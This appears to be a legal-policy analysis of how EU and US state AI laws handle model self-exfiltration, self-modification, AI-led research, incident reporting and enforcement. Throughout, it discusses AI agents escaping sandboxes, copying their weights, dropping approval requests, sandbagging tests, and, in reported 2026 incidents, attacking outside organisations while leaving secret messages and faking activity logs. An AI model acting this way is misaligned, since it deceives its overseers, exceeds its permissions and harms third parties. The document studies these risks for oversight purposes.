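The argument is weaker for a model that might copy itself, because the danger also depends on what the model tends to do. Suppose a company's model completes 40% of a set of replication tasks and a public model completes 50%. If the company's model is also less capable in other respects, it is exempt, even if it has resisted shutdown in tests and the public model never has.

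The Code also sets no method for comparing capabilities. A model could be worse than a public model at law and mathematics but better at hacking. The safer reading is that the public model must be better at everything relevant to the risk, but a company could argue for comparing average scores. The company must at least compare each version separately, and versions can differ in the tools they have. An exemption for a basic chatbot would not automatically cover an agent built on the same weights, so in practice the company would have to protect the shared weights.

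More models will qualify for the exemption as open models improve. A company might have to guard a model in January and be free to stop in June because a competitor has published a stronger one. Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity, has no such exemption. An official could still use it to demand some protection, but that argument would be hard to win against a company that had followed the Code.

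### Can a model be an "internal party" in California?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties", but it does not require any particular security measures. The statute does not define "party", so it is debatable whether a model that moves its own weights is one.

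The wording gives some support for reading "parties" to include the model. The statute uses "person" when it defines developers and their affiliates, so "parties" could be a deliberately broader term. This reading would also fit the provision's purpose, because stolen weights are equally dangerous whether a person or the model moved them.

The case against this reading is stronger. In law, a party is normally a person or an organisation, and the statute uses "third party" in that sense elsewhere. Where legislators were concerned about the model's own actions, they named the model. For example, a framework must separately cover the risk of "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms" when the company uses the model internally.

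The question matters less for internal models, because the developer must already describe, under that separate topic, how it manages their attempts to get around controls. It matters more for models that customers use. If a customer's agent attacked the developer's server to reach its own weights, the attack would not be a risk from internal use. The framework's other topics would cover the attack if it could lead to a catastrophe as the statute defines one, or if it counted as a critical safety incident, for example because the theft of the weights led to someone's injury. If a model did count as a party, the provision would also cover a model that altered its own weights, since it includes modification as well as transfer.

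The larger weakness is that the developer only has to describe its practices. The US advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company could say it does "essentially nothing" about these risks because it considers them unimportant. ARI preferred the original text of New York's RAISE Act, which would have required reasonable cybersecurity protections. The act has since been amended.

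A company under the Code can also choose its own methods, but it still has to achieve the listed objectives. A framework whose only safeguard was strong passwords might satisfy California's provision on weights, but it would clearly fail Appendix 4.

### Systems that change after approval

Securing the weights does little about a system that changes in other ways. A hiring tool may keep learning from new applications, and an office assistant may edit the settings that limit what it can do. After either change, the system is different from the one the company tested.

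The AI Act deals with this through "substantial modification", an idea from product safety law. It applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as medical devices. Under Article 3(23), which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, a change is a substantial modification if it meets all of these conditions:

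- It happens after the system has gone on the market or into service.
- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements.
- It affects whether the system meets those requirements, or it changes the system's intended purpose.

The system then needs a new conformity assessment, even if the current user keeps it, according to the text of Article 43(4) in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*. The provider may not have to repeat the whole assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains that the European Commission's general guide to product rules lets manufacturers skip tests on anything the change did not affect.

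These rules are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) mentions delays in writing technical standards and in setting up national assessment arrangements.

The definition of a substantial modification depends on what changed, regardless of who changed it. If a high-risk system itself disabled the step at which a person approves its decisions, that would almost certainly be a substantial modification, because the Act requires human oversight and no sensible provider would have planned to lose it. The provider would still have to notice the change before it could arrange a new assessment.

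Under the Act, an outside company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. Responsibility is less clear when no human made the change. CERRE describes a general-purpose assistant with planning skills and access to tools that starts doing high-risk work nobody deployed it to do. For example, an assistant meant to tidy the personnel department's files might begin ranking job applicants. The Act places responsibility on whoever changed the system's purpose, but here the change came from the assistant's own behaviour. CERRE thinks companies may need further guidance on this.

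### Changes that the provider planned

Some systems are meant to keep learning after they go on sale, which the European Commission's *Recital 128* describes as automatically adapting how they carry out their functions. The resulting changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them in the initial conformity assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation.

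For example, the provider of a hiring tool might document that its accuracy can vary between 88% and 94% as it learns, and that its shortlisting rates for men and women will stay within 3 percentage points of each other. The tool would need no new assessment if its accuracy rose from 90% to 92%. But if the gap in shortlisting rates grew to 5 points, the tool would be outside the assessed range, and the exemption would probably no longer apply.

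Article 15(4) also requires providers of systems that learn in this way to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, feedback loops in which biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. If the hiring tool shortlists few people over 50, the employer hires few of them, and the tool may learn from those hiring decisions that older people are unsuitable. This is a kind of self-modification, but the duty is aimed at bias and would not help much with a system that learned to avoid its monitors.

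The exemption for planned changes gives providers a reason to define those changes broadly. If the hiring tool's documentation allowed accuracy to fall to 60%, almost nothing the tool learned would trigger a new assessment. Whoever checks the documentation would have to reject such a wide range, but for many high-risk systems the provider does the checking itself.

A planned change can also affect other systems. In one of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses a tool that estimates how risky surgery is for each patient. A second tool monitors patients afterwards and raises the alarm sooner for those the first tool rated high-risk. The first tool's provider retrains it on newer data, as its plan allows, and some patients' ratings change. The second tool may now raise the alarm too late for some of them, although nobody has modified it. CERRE wants clearer rules on who is responsible in such cases,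 which may become common as companies connect agents from different providers.

### How US change-control plans compare

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, also lets manufacturers plan changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and their likely impact. The agency published the first version of this guidance in December 2024 and the current one in August 2025, according to National Law Review.

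Suppose a company sells software that looks for strokes on brain scans. Its plan is to retrain the software every three months on images from new scanners, test each version on 2,000 stored scans, and install it only if it finds at least 92% of the strokes. The plan would work like this:

| What happens | Result |
|---|---|
| The new version finds 94% of strokes | The company installs it without a new submission to the FDA |
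| The new version finds 90% | The company keeps the old version |
| The new version also looks for tumours | The plan does not cover this, so the company can't rely on it |

The EU would probably treat the first change in much the same way. The main difference is that the FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to sell the device, which makes it harder for a company to write a plan that permits almost anything. The EU usually requires an outside body to assess medical devices of this kind, but not most other systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk.

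Change-control plans work well when a product has one job and a measure of success. A provider couldn't list every acceptable change to a coding agent that does thousands of tasks. It could instead list the few things that must never change without human approval, such as the agent's permissions, its instructions to ask before deleting files, and the software that monitors it. If the agent altered any of them, the provider would block the new version and test it again.

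### Re-assessing a general-purpose model

The product rules cover AI systems with a particular high-risk use. For the general-purpose models inside them, the Code has its own rule in Measure 7.6. A signatory must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. It must base the update on a full new assessment. Possible grounds include:

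- a material change in what the model can do, what it tends to do or which tools it has
- a material change in how people use it
- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one
- better testing methods, or other evidence that the earlier tests were misleading

The rule covers more than substantial modification. It includes changes in a model's tendencies, so a company might have to act because its model had begun to mislead monitors, even if its test scores stayed the same. The rule can also apply when the model has not changed. If researchers found a better way to detect sandbagging, a company that had relied on the old method might need to retest its model.

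The timing is less satisfactory. The company must finish the new assessment before customers get a version it has deliberately changed, but if it discovers a change that it did not make, it only has to complete the update within a "reasonable" time.

Suppose a coding agent can write notes to itself for later sessions. In January it writes that approval requests slow down the work, and it gradually stops making them. The company finds out on 1 March. If its engineers had planned this change, they would have had to assess it in advance, but because the agent made it, customers may use the altered agent for weeks while the company investigates. Measure 4.2 provides some protection because it requires the company to restrict or withdraw the model if it concludes that the risk is unacceptable, but the company may not be able to conclude this until it has done the tests.

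SB 53's transparency reports also cover "substantially modified" models, but each developer defines that term and explains its criteria in its framework. One company might publish a new report after any further training, and another only when it gives the model a new name. A model that changed itself while in use inside the company would not trigger a report.

### Models that help to build their successors

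A model can also shape a future model without changing itself. It might write the training software, produce the training data, grade the new model's answers or test the new model for dangerous behaviour. If the older model has learned to hide its mistakes and rewards answers that hide theirs, the new model may learn to do the same.

The Code requires signatories to disclose this kind of work. Under Measure 7.1, the Model Report must describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Under Measure 7.3, the company must also describe in general terms how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI, and how future versions may differ in their abilities and tendencies.

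These descriptions should let the AI Office see when a company relies on one model to judge another. If the same model wrote the training data and ran the safety tests, an official reading this would have good reason to ask whether a person had checked the results. But the descriptions can be brief, and the Code doesn't require companies to give figures on how much of the work AI does.

Appendix 4's section on insiders lists one practical safeguard against sabotage by models, which is to check the training data for signs of tampering. This would help if an older model had slipped harmful examples into the data. It might not catch a change in the training software, although another part of the appendix requires security reviews of software that can access the model's weights.

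A company might choose to publish figures on how much of its research AI leads, but outsiders would find them hard to interpret. For example, they would struggle to tell what it meant if the reported share rose from 1% to 28% in six months.

The company made the ratings with its own models and counts a project as AI-led even if people supervised the work.

Rating errors could make a large difference. If the true share was 20% and the raters wrongly counted a tenth of the remaining work as led by AI, the result would be 28% (20% + 10% of 80%). But the same error rate six months earlier would have produced at least 10%, and the company reported 1%, so a constant error rate can't explain most of the increase. A change in the raters or in how generously they judged could explain more of it, which is a good reason for outsiders to repeat the ratings.

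### Does any law limit AI-led research?

Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 limits how much of a new model's development a company may hand over to AI. The AI Act's research exemption covers work on a model before it goes on the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions. The Act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. A company that uses a model already on sale to build the next one must still assess the older model's risks, but the Act doesn't restrict how the company does the research.

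The Code goes further by requiring companies that sign it to find their models' risks acceptable before going ahead, including risks from the ability to automate AI research. One company could define a risk tier at which it would stop if its model could do a research team's work unaided, while another could accept the same ability with extra monitoring. In California, a large developer must describe how it manages such risks from internal use, but the law does not require it to stop.

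A legal cap on the share of AI-led work would be a poor solution. If the cap were 25%, a company at 26% could comply by listing an engineer as the nominal lead on a few more projects. The cap would also apply equally to a model that tidied up old code and one that designed its successor's safety tests, although the second is far more dangerous.

A narrower rule could apply to the decisions where a deceptive model would do the most harm. If an older model proposes changes to a new model's training or to the software that monitors it, the rule might require a named person to approve every change after a review that does not rely only on the older model's account. Approvals might become a formality if the older model proposed hundreds of changes a day, so the rule could also require engineers to examine a random sample in depth. An inspector could check the records to see whether they had.

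## Reporting incidents of deception and escape

If a model escapes or deceives its developer, the authorities may find out only if the developer tells them. California, New York and Illinois require reports of some such incidents, but in most cases only after someone has died or been injured. The EU's Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report a serious security breach in which a model takes its own weights, even if nobody is harmed.

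California's rule had an early test in July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI broke out of an internal evaluation and attacked another company. State officials concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident.

### What counts as an incident in California

SB 53 requires frontier developers, whatever their revenue, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The definition, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, covers four kinds of incident:

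- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

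An escape is therefore not reportable in itself. If a model copied its weights to 20 servers in ten countries, its developer would have to report the incident only if the model had also deceived the developer or someone had been hurt.

The injury can be slight. If a developer loses control of a model that runs factory machinery and a worker breaks a finger, the developer must report the incident. Oddly, if the model destroys $400 million of equipment but injures nobody, the developer probably doesn't have to report it, because property damage seems to count only as part of a catastrophic risk, where the threshold is $1 billion.

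An earlier version of the bill was broader. Legislators made changes to meet opposition, including limiting some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

### Deception that injures nobody

Deception of the developer is the only kind of incident a developer may have to report before any harm occurs. The developer must report it only if it undermines the developer's controls or monitoring and meets the other two conditions.

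The condition about catastrophic risk excludes many cases. The coding assistant that asks permission only during tests has misled its developer, but it would be hard to argue that deleting customers' files makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The argument would be much easier if the same assistant managed software for a power grid.

The exception for evaluations, like the EU's exemption for research, leaves developers free to study deception. They would do less of this if they had to report every deceptive answer in a test to the state. Suppose a company runs 10,000 tests designed to elicit deception from a model, and the model deceives in 40 of them. Without the exception, the company might have to consider reporting 40 incidents that all happened in the laboratory.

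Whether the exception covers sandbagging, where a model deliberately fails a test, depends on what the test is for. The exception clearly covers the chemistry scenario in Apollo Research and OpenAI's study, because the researchers were watching for deliberate failure. It probably doesn't cover a model that deliberately fails an ordinary test of its hacking ability, because that test is designed to measure hacking. The developer might then have to report the deception, provided that it noticed and that the hidden ability was dangerous enough.

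### Deadlines and contents in three states

New York and Illinois copied California's four kinds of incident almost word for word, but they give developers less time:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
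| Who receives the normal report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general |
| First yearly summary of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

The deadlines also start at different points. In California, the 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, according to the reporting section of the statute on Counsel Stack. If a company investigated for two months before concluding that its model had deceived it, the company might claim that it discovered the incident only then. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) makes this claim harder to make, because the 72 hours can start once the developer knows enough to have a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. The Illinois General Assembly text uses the same test.

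The 24-hour rule applies only when an event already qualifies as "a critical safety incident" and poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Suppose a developer learns that an escaped model has reached a hospital's computers and may shut down its ventilators within hours. If the model did not deceive the developer and has not yet injured anyone, the event doesn't fit any of the four kinds of critical safety incident. Read literally, the 24-hour duty would begin only after the first injury. No sensible company would wait, and other laws might require it to act, but the reporting rule does little to ensure a warning when one would be most useful.

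The reports can be very short. California's form has to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The statement could be a single sentence, such as "A model altered its activity log and copied its weights to a rented server." An official would not learn from it how the model got out, how long the company took to notice, or whether a copy was still running.

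*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists the kinds of detail an authority would need, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, which instructions and incentives the model had, whether there had been earlier warnings, and how much effort it took to regain control. Some of these facts would help show whether the incident was alarming or mostly the result of a badly built test.

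Members of the public can also report incidents in all three states. California's office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. A public report could matter if the victim of an attack knew about it before the developer did. However, the victim would rarely know whether the model had deceived its developer, and that deception may be what makes the attack reportable.

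The reports are exempt from public records laws. California's yearly summary will be anonymous and will combine all the incidents the office has reviewed, so outsiders may not be able to tell which company an incident involved. The states can pass incident reports to the federal government. New York can also share the summaries of risk from internal use, according to the New York State Senate. The corresponding provision in Illinois mentions only incident reports, and California's mentions only incident reports and reports from employees.

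### What the EU's Code requires

Under Commitment 9 of the Code, signatories must track, document and report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including before its release. Samwald and colleagues set a deadline for the first report according to what the model led to, directly or indirectly:

| Result | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
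| Serious cybersecurity breach, including self-exfiltration of weights and cyberattacks | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadline for reporting a security breach is shorter than the one for reporting a death, which makes sense because a breach can still be spreading when the company discovers it.

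The time limit for reporting starts when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The company must look for incidents in sources such as police and media reports, social media and incident databases. It must also tell users and other companies how to report incidents to it.

The first report has to cover seven subjects:

- when the incident began and ended
- the harm and who suffered it
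- the chain of events
- the model involved
- the available material on the model's part in the incident
- what the company has done or plans to do
- what it recommends that the authorities do

The company can note in the report anything it doesn't yet know. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report adds an analysis of the root cause, including the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. It also covers related patterns, such as data on near misses. The company must keep its records for at least five years.

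These reports would contain answers to many of Arnold and Llerena's questions, but they are confidential, and the Code doesn't require companies to publish them. Samwald and colleagues add that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may make companies more willing to file one.

The deadlines in days apply only to signatories. Article 55 of the AI Act requires other providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but does not specify a number of days.

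### A model copies itself and injures nobody

Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, which puts it above the threshold in all three states and the EU. The company has signed the Code. On 1 March 2027, the model copies its weights to a rented server while working on the company's own software. An engineer discovers the copy on 4 March, and the company deletes it the next day. Nobody is injured, and the server bill is $900.

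What the company must report in the United States depends on whether the model tried to hide the transfer:

| Rules | The model hid nothing | The model altered the log to look like a routine backup |
|---|---|---|
| California | No report | Report by 19 March, if the incident shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| New York | No report | Report by 7 March, on the same condition |
| Illinois | No report | Report by 7 March, on the same condition |
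| EU Code | Report by 9 March | Report by 9 March |

In the first version, the model has exfiltrated its weights and been outside the company's control for four days, but the states don't require the company to report either event unless someone is injured.

In the second version, altering the log was a deceptive technique that undermined the company's monitoring. The model was doing ordinary work, so the exception for evaluations doesn't apply. Whether the company should report the incident then depends on how dangerous the copy could have been. The company should report it if the model performs well on hacking tests, because a hidden copy could plausibly have contributed to a very damaging attack. If the model can do little except copy itself, the company could reasonably decide that it has nothing to report. The company makes this judgement itself, and if it doesn't report the incident,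 the state won't know about it.

Under the Code, the company's duty to report does not depend on whether the model was honest. The Code counts even unauthorised access to the weights as self-exfiltration, so the company might have to report a model that gained access to its weights but failed to move them. If the company sent its first report on 9 March and resolved the incident on 20 April, it would owe an update by 6 April and a final report by 19 June. If it could not be sure that it had deleted every copy, it would struggle to call the incident resolved and would have to keep sending updates.

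In the EU, the company could still argue that it doesn't have to report a harmless escape because it isn't a serious incident. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, in Article 3(49), lists death, serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. It doesn't list cybersecurity breaches, and the Code gives the Act's definitions priority over its own wording.

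This argument is fairly weak, because it would make the five-day deadline for self-exfiltration almost pointless. The Code also tells signatories to interpret it in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. Even if the argument succeeded, the escape would still be a near miss, which the Code defines as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A near miss can require the company to redo its risk assessment and update its Model Report, so the AI Office might still learn of the escape, but later.

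### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, during an evaluation of the agents' hacking ability. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the agents to a sandbox without internet access. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to do better on the test. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 agents found a message board that agents were using to communicate, and 700 joined the attack.

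The dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Arnold and Llerena, and Mission Local:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses their involvement |
| 10 August | A California official states that the attack was not reportable |
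| Late August | METR and Redwood Research publish an outside investigation |

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own, before OpenAI connected it with the test. In July it was still unclear whether the agents had taken customer or partner data, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Nobody was physically injured.

OpenAI's public statement came a day after its discovery, sooner than any of the reporting rules would have required. If the deadlines ran from 20 July, a report would have been due by 25 July under the Code and by 4 August under the California law, if it applied. The 72-hour limits in New York and Illinois would have ended on 23 July, had those laws been in force. But OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity as early as May, and the outside investigators agreed to examine only the period from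 26 June to 13 July. A rule based on reasonable belief could therefore lead to a dispute about what the company knew before the attack.

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". According to KQED, OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities, but this contact is separate from a report under SB 53.

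The duty to report is clearer under the Code. OpenAI has signed it, Commitment 9 covers models under test, and cyberattacks are among the breaches that a company must report within five days. OpenAI could still have raised the argument from Article 3(49) or claimed that the breach was not "serious", though the second claim would be hard to defend for an attack by 700 agents on another company's systems. Reports to the AI Office are confidential, so the lack of a public announcement would not show whether OpenAI had sent one.

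### Is a hacking test designed to elicit deception?

The attack caused no deaths or injuries and limited financial damage, so it could have been reportable in California only as deception of the developer. KQED reported that SB 53 "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree, and their reading fits the statute better because the exception covers an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. OpenAI had designed its test to measure how well the agents could hack a target inside the sandbox.

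OpenAI built the sandbox to contain the agents, so it was one of the company's own controls and not part of the hacking test. That makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that the escape was simply more of the behaviour such a test is meant to bring out, which is getting past security measures.

A test of an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model fits the exception better, at least at first. In April a researcher challenged the model to break out of an isolated system and send a message, and it did. It then went further than asked and found a way to the wider internet. The researcher had designed the test to elicit the escape, but arguably not what followed. If the exception covered everything a model did after such a test began, developers could bring almost any escape within it by describing their tests broadly.

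OpenAI's agents must also have used deceptive techniques. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The investigation by METR and Redwood Research later found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. Faking a log is a fairly clear example of deceiving a developer to undermine its monitoring.

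These findings became public about two weeks after Snow's testimony. The office may already have known about the logs, so the timing doesn't show that its decision was wrong. But a decision about deception can depend on evidence that takes weeks to collect, and the reporting rule doesn't require a company to collect that evidence once it has decided it has nothing to report.

Arnold and Llerena consider the condition about catastrophic risk the hardest to meet, because the attack fell far short of mass injury or $1 billion in damage. Apart from the scale of the damage, the attack fit California's definition of catastrophic risk, which names two things the agents did: evade their developer's control and carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

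The statute doesn't explain how to measure an increase in risk. Suppose experts had put the chance of such a model contributing to a catastrophe within a year at 0.1% before the attack and 0.5% afterwards. The risk would be five times higher but still small, and lawyers could disagree about whether this increase was material. Both the office's conclusion and the opposite one are therefore defensible.

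### Anthropic and the other incidents of 2026

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had also broken into outside organisations during tests. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* puts the number at three. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), misconfigured evaluations caused the incidents, which dated back to April. They involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

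SB 53 did not cover these incidents either, according to Mission Local. The case for reporting them as deception looks weaker than in the Hugging Face attack. If a misconfigured test lets a model reach real systems, the model may attack them while trying to complete the test, without hiding anything from its developer. The harm to the three organisations would be the same. Under the Code, the reason for the attack doesn't matter at this stage, and Anthropic, which has signed, would have had five days to report each serious breach after learning of it.

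The deadlines start when the company discovers an incident or becomes aware of its model's part in it, so the gap between April and 30 July does not by itself show that the report was late. Testers may not notice for some time that a test is misconfigured if they believe the systems under attack are fake.

Mission Local describes two further cases. Meta disclosed that its AI gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. Meta has not signed the Code, so any duty to report to the AI Office would come from Article 55, which sets no five-day deadline. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. That incident has the most obvious connection with the EU because the target was in a member state.

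The May incident also shows the limits of relying on companies to report incidents. The public learned of it from journalists about four months later. KQED pointed out in July that a developer that has announced no escapes may have had none or may have decided not to disclose them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

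### Should harmless escapes be reportable?

OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill from 2024. In August 2026, the company asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

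This would cover attacks like the one on Hugging Face, but not the hypothetical model that copied its weights to a rented server, because that model didn't break into anyone else's systems. The wording that Engadget quotes also calls for monitoring but doesn't mention reporting, so a company that discovered an attack could still have no clear duty to tell the state.

Arnold and Llerena propose making model theft and loss of control reportable even when they cause no harm. Developers would also report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as hacking, or show a failure of security. Under these criteria, no one would have to prove deception before an investigation. New York's original act came closer to this approach because its list of safety incidents included the "escape of model weights", according to the National Law Review. The state dropped that wording when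 it adopted California's definition.

The main objection to a broad reporting duty is that it could overwhelm officials with trivial reports. AI agents often fail in small ways, and an office that received 5,000 reports a year might overlook the five that mattered. Companies might also monitor their models less closely if they had to report everything they found.

Both problems are manageable. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could combine less urgent incidents into periodic reports, and that in an emergency a company could send a simple notice first and the details later. The reporting duty could also start with a short list of events that should be rare, such as a model moving its weights out of secure storage or gaining access to another organisation's systems. Reporting a date and a few sentences takes a developer very little effort, so it is hard to justify waiting for an injury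 before requiring a report.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, also concludes that California needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The Office of Emergency Services can improve its form and decide how to sort the reports, but the reporting section doesn't let it add new kinds of incident. The legislature would have to change the definition.

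Until then, American officials may learn more about escapes from the EU than from California. A Californian company could have to send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on an escape that it had no duty to report to California. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the European Commission and member states to share confidential information with countries outside the EU under suitable agreements.

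## Audits, investigations and penalties

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to an AI model, restrict its sale and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation but cannot test the model itself. If a model escapes or deceives its developer after release, the authorities under both laws have to show that the company failed in a duty such as assessing the risk or following its own framework.

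### What the AI Office can demand

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office does most of the work. The main powers are:

1. Requesting information. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, this covers the provider's safety documents and anything else needed to judge whether it complies.
2. Evaluating the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this if the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the scientific panel that advises the AI Office.
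3. Requesting action. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk, restrict sales, or withdraw or recall the model. It can also make a provider's own promises binding.
4. Imposing a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can fine a provider that refuses access to a model or gives misleading answers to its requests, even if the Commission never proves that the model is dangerous.

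The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, explains how evaluations work. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, its source code and the same access that the company's own employees have. Its testers can also inspect and change the model's state while it runs. This could help them evaluate a model that deliberately underperforms, because they would not have to rely only on its answers.

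The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record the tests, so that the provider cannot see the tasks or train later models on them.

The Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has initial evidence of a breach and there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety.

It is less certain whether the AI Office has enough staff to use these powers well. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the office is adding 38 people, whose work also includes deepfakes and cyber threats. They can interview company employees, and the Commission has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building secure environments where it can test the most advanced models itself. Until these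 are ready, it will probably have to rely more on the companies' own results.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, confirmed the requests that day.

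One of the two sets of requests asked about security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and asked about copyright and training data, so a company that received a request was not necessarily under suspicion over a dangerous model.

The document's title, "Simple request for information", could mislead a provider into thinking that a reply is always optional. According to Mondaq, a company does not have to answer a simple request from the AI Office about an AI system. For general-purpose models, however, the provider "shall supply" the information under Article 91 and can be fined under Article 101 for failing to do so.

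OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their agents' attacks on outside organisations before the public knew, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office later decided that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites a Euronews report. The office asked how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected European companies, and how each developer had since changed its risk assessments. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the replies arrived on 24 November.

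In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not imposed any sanction by then, according to KultureGeek.

Formal proceedings could take a long time. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The company can then challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission normally has five years from the breach to impose a fine, but each new request for information restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years. The limit can be longer if a court case interrupts the process.

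### Does the AI Act cover a model under test?

It is uncertain whether the AI Act applied to the agents, because they attacked outside organisations during tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises this question, and Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about the answer.

The companies' best argument comes from the Act's definitions. As Huxiu explains, the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A "provider" is a company that places a model on the market, so a model still in the laboratory may legally have no provider, and nobody to whom the duties apply.

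The Commission can point to Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from developing a model, as well as from selling it. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

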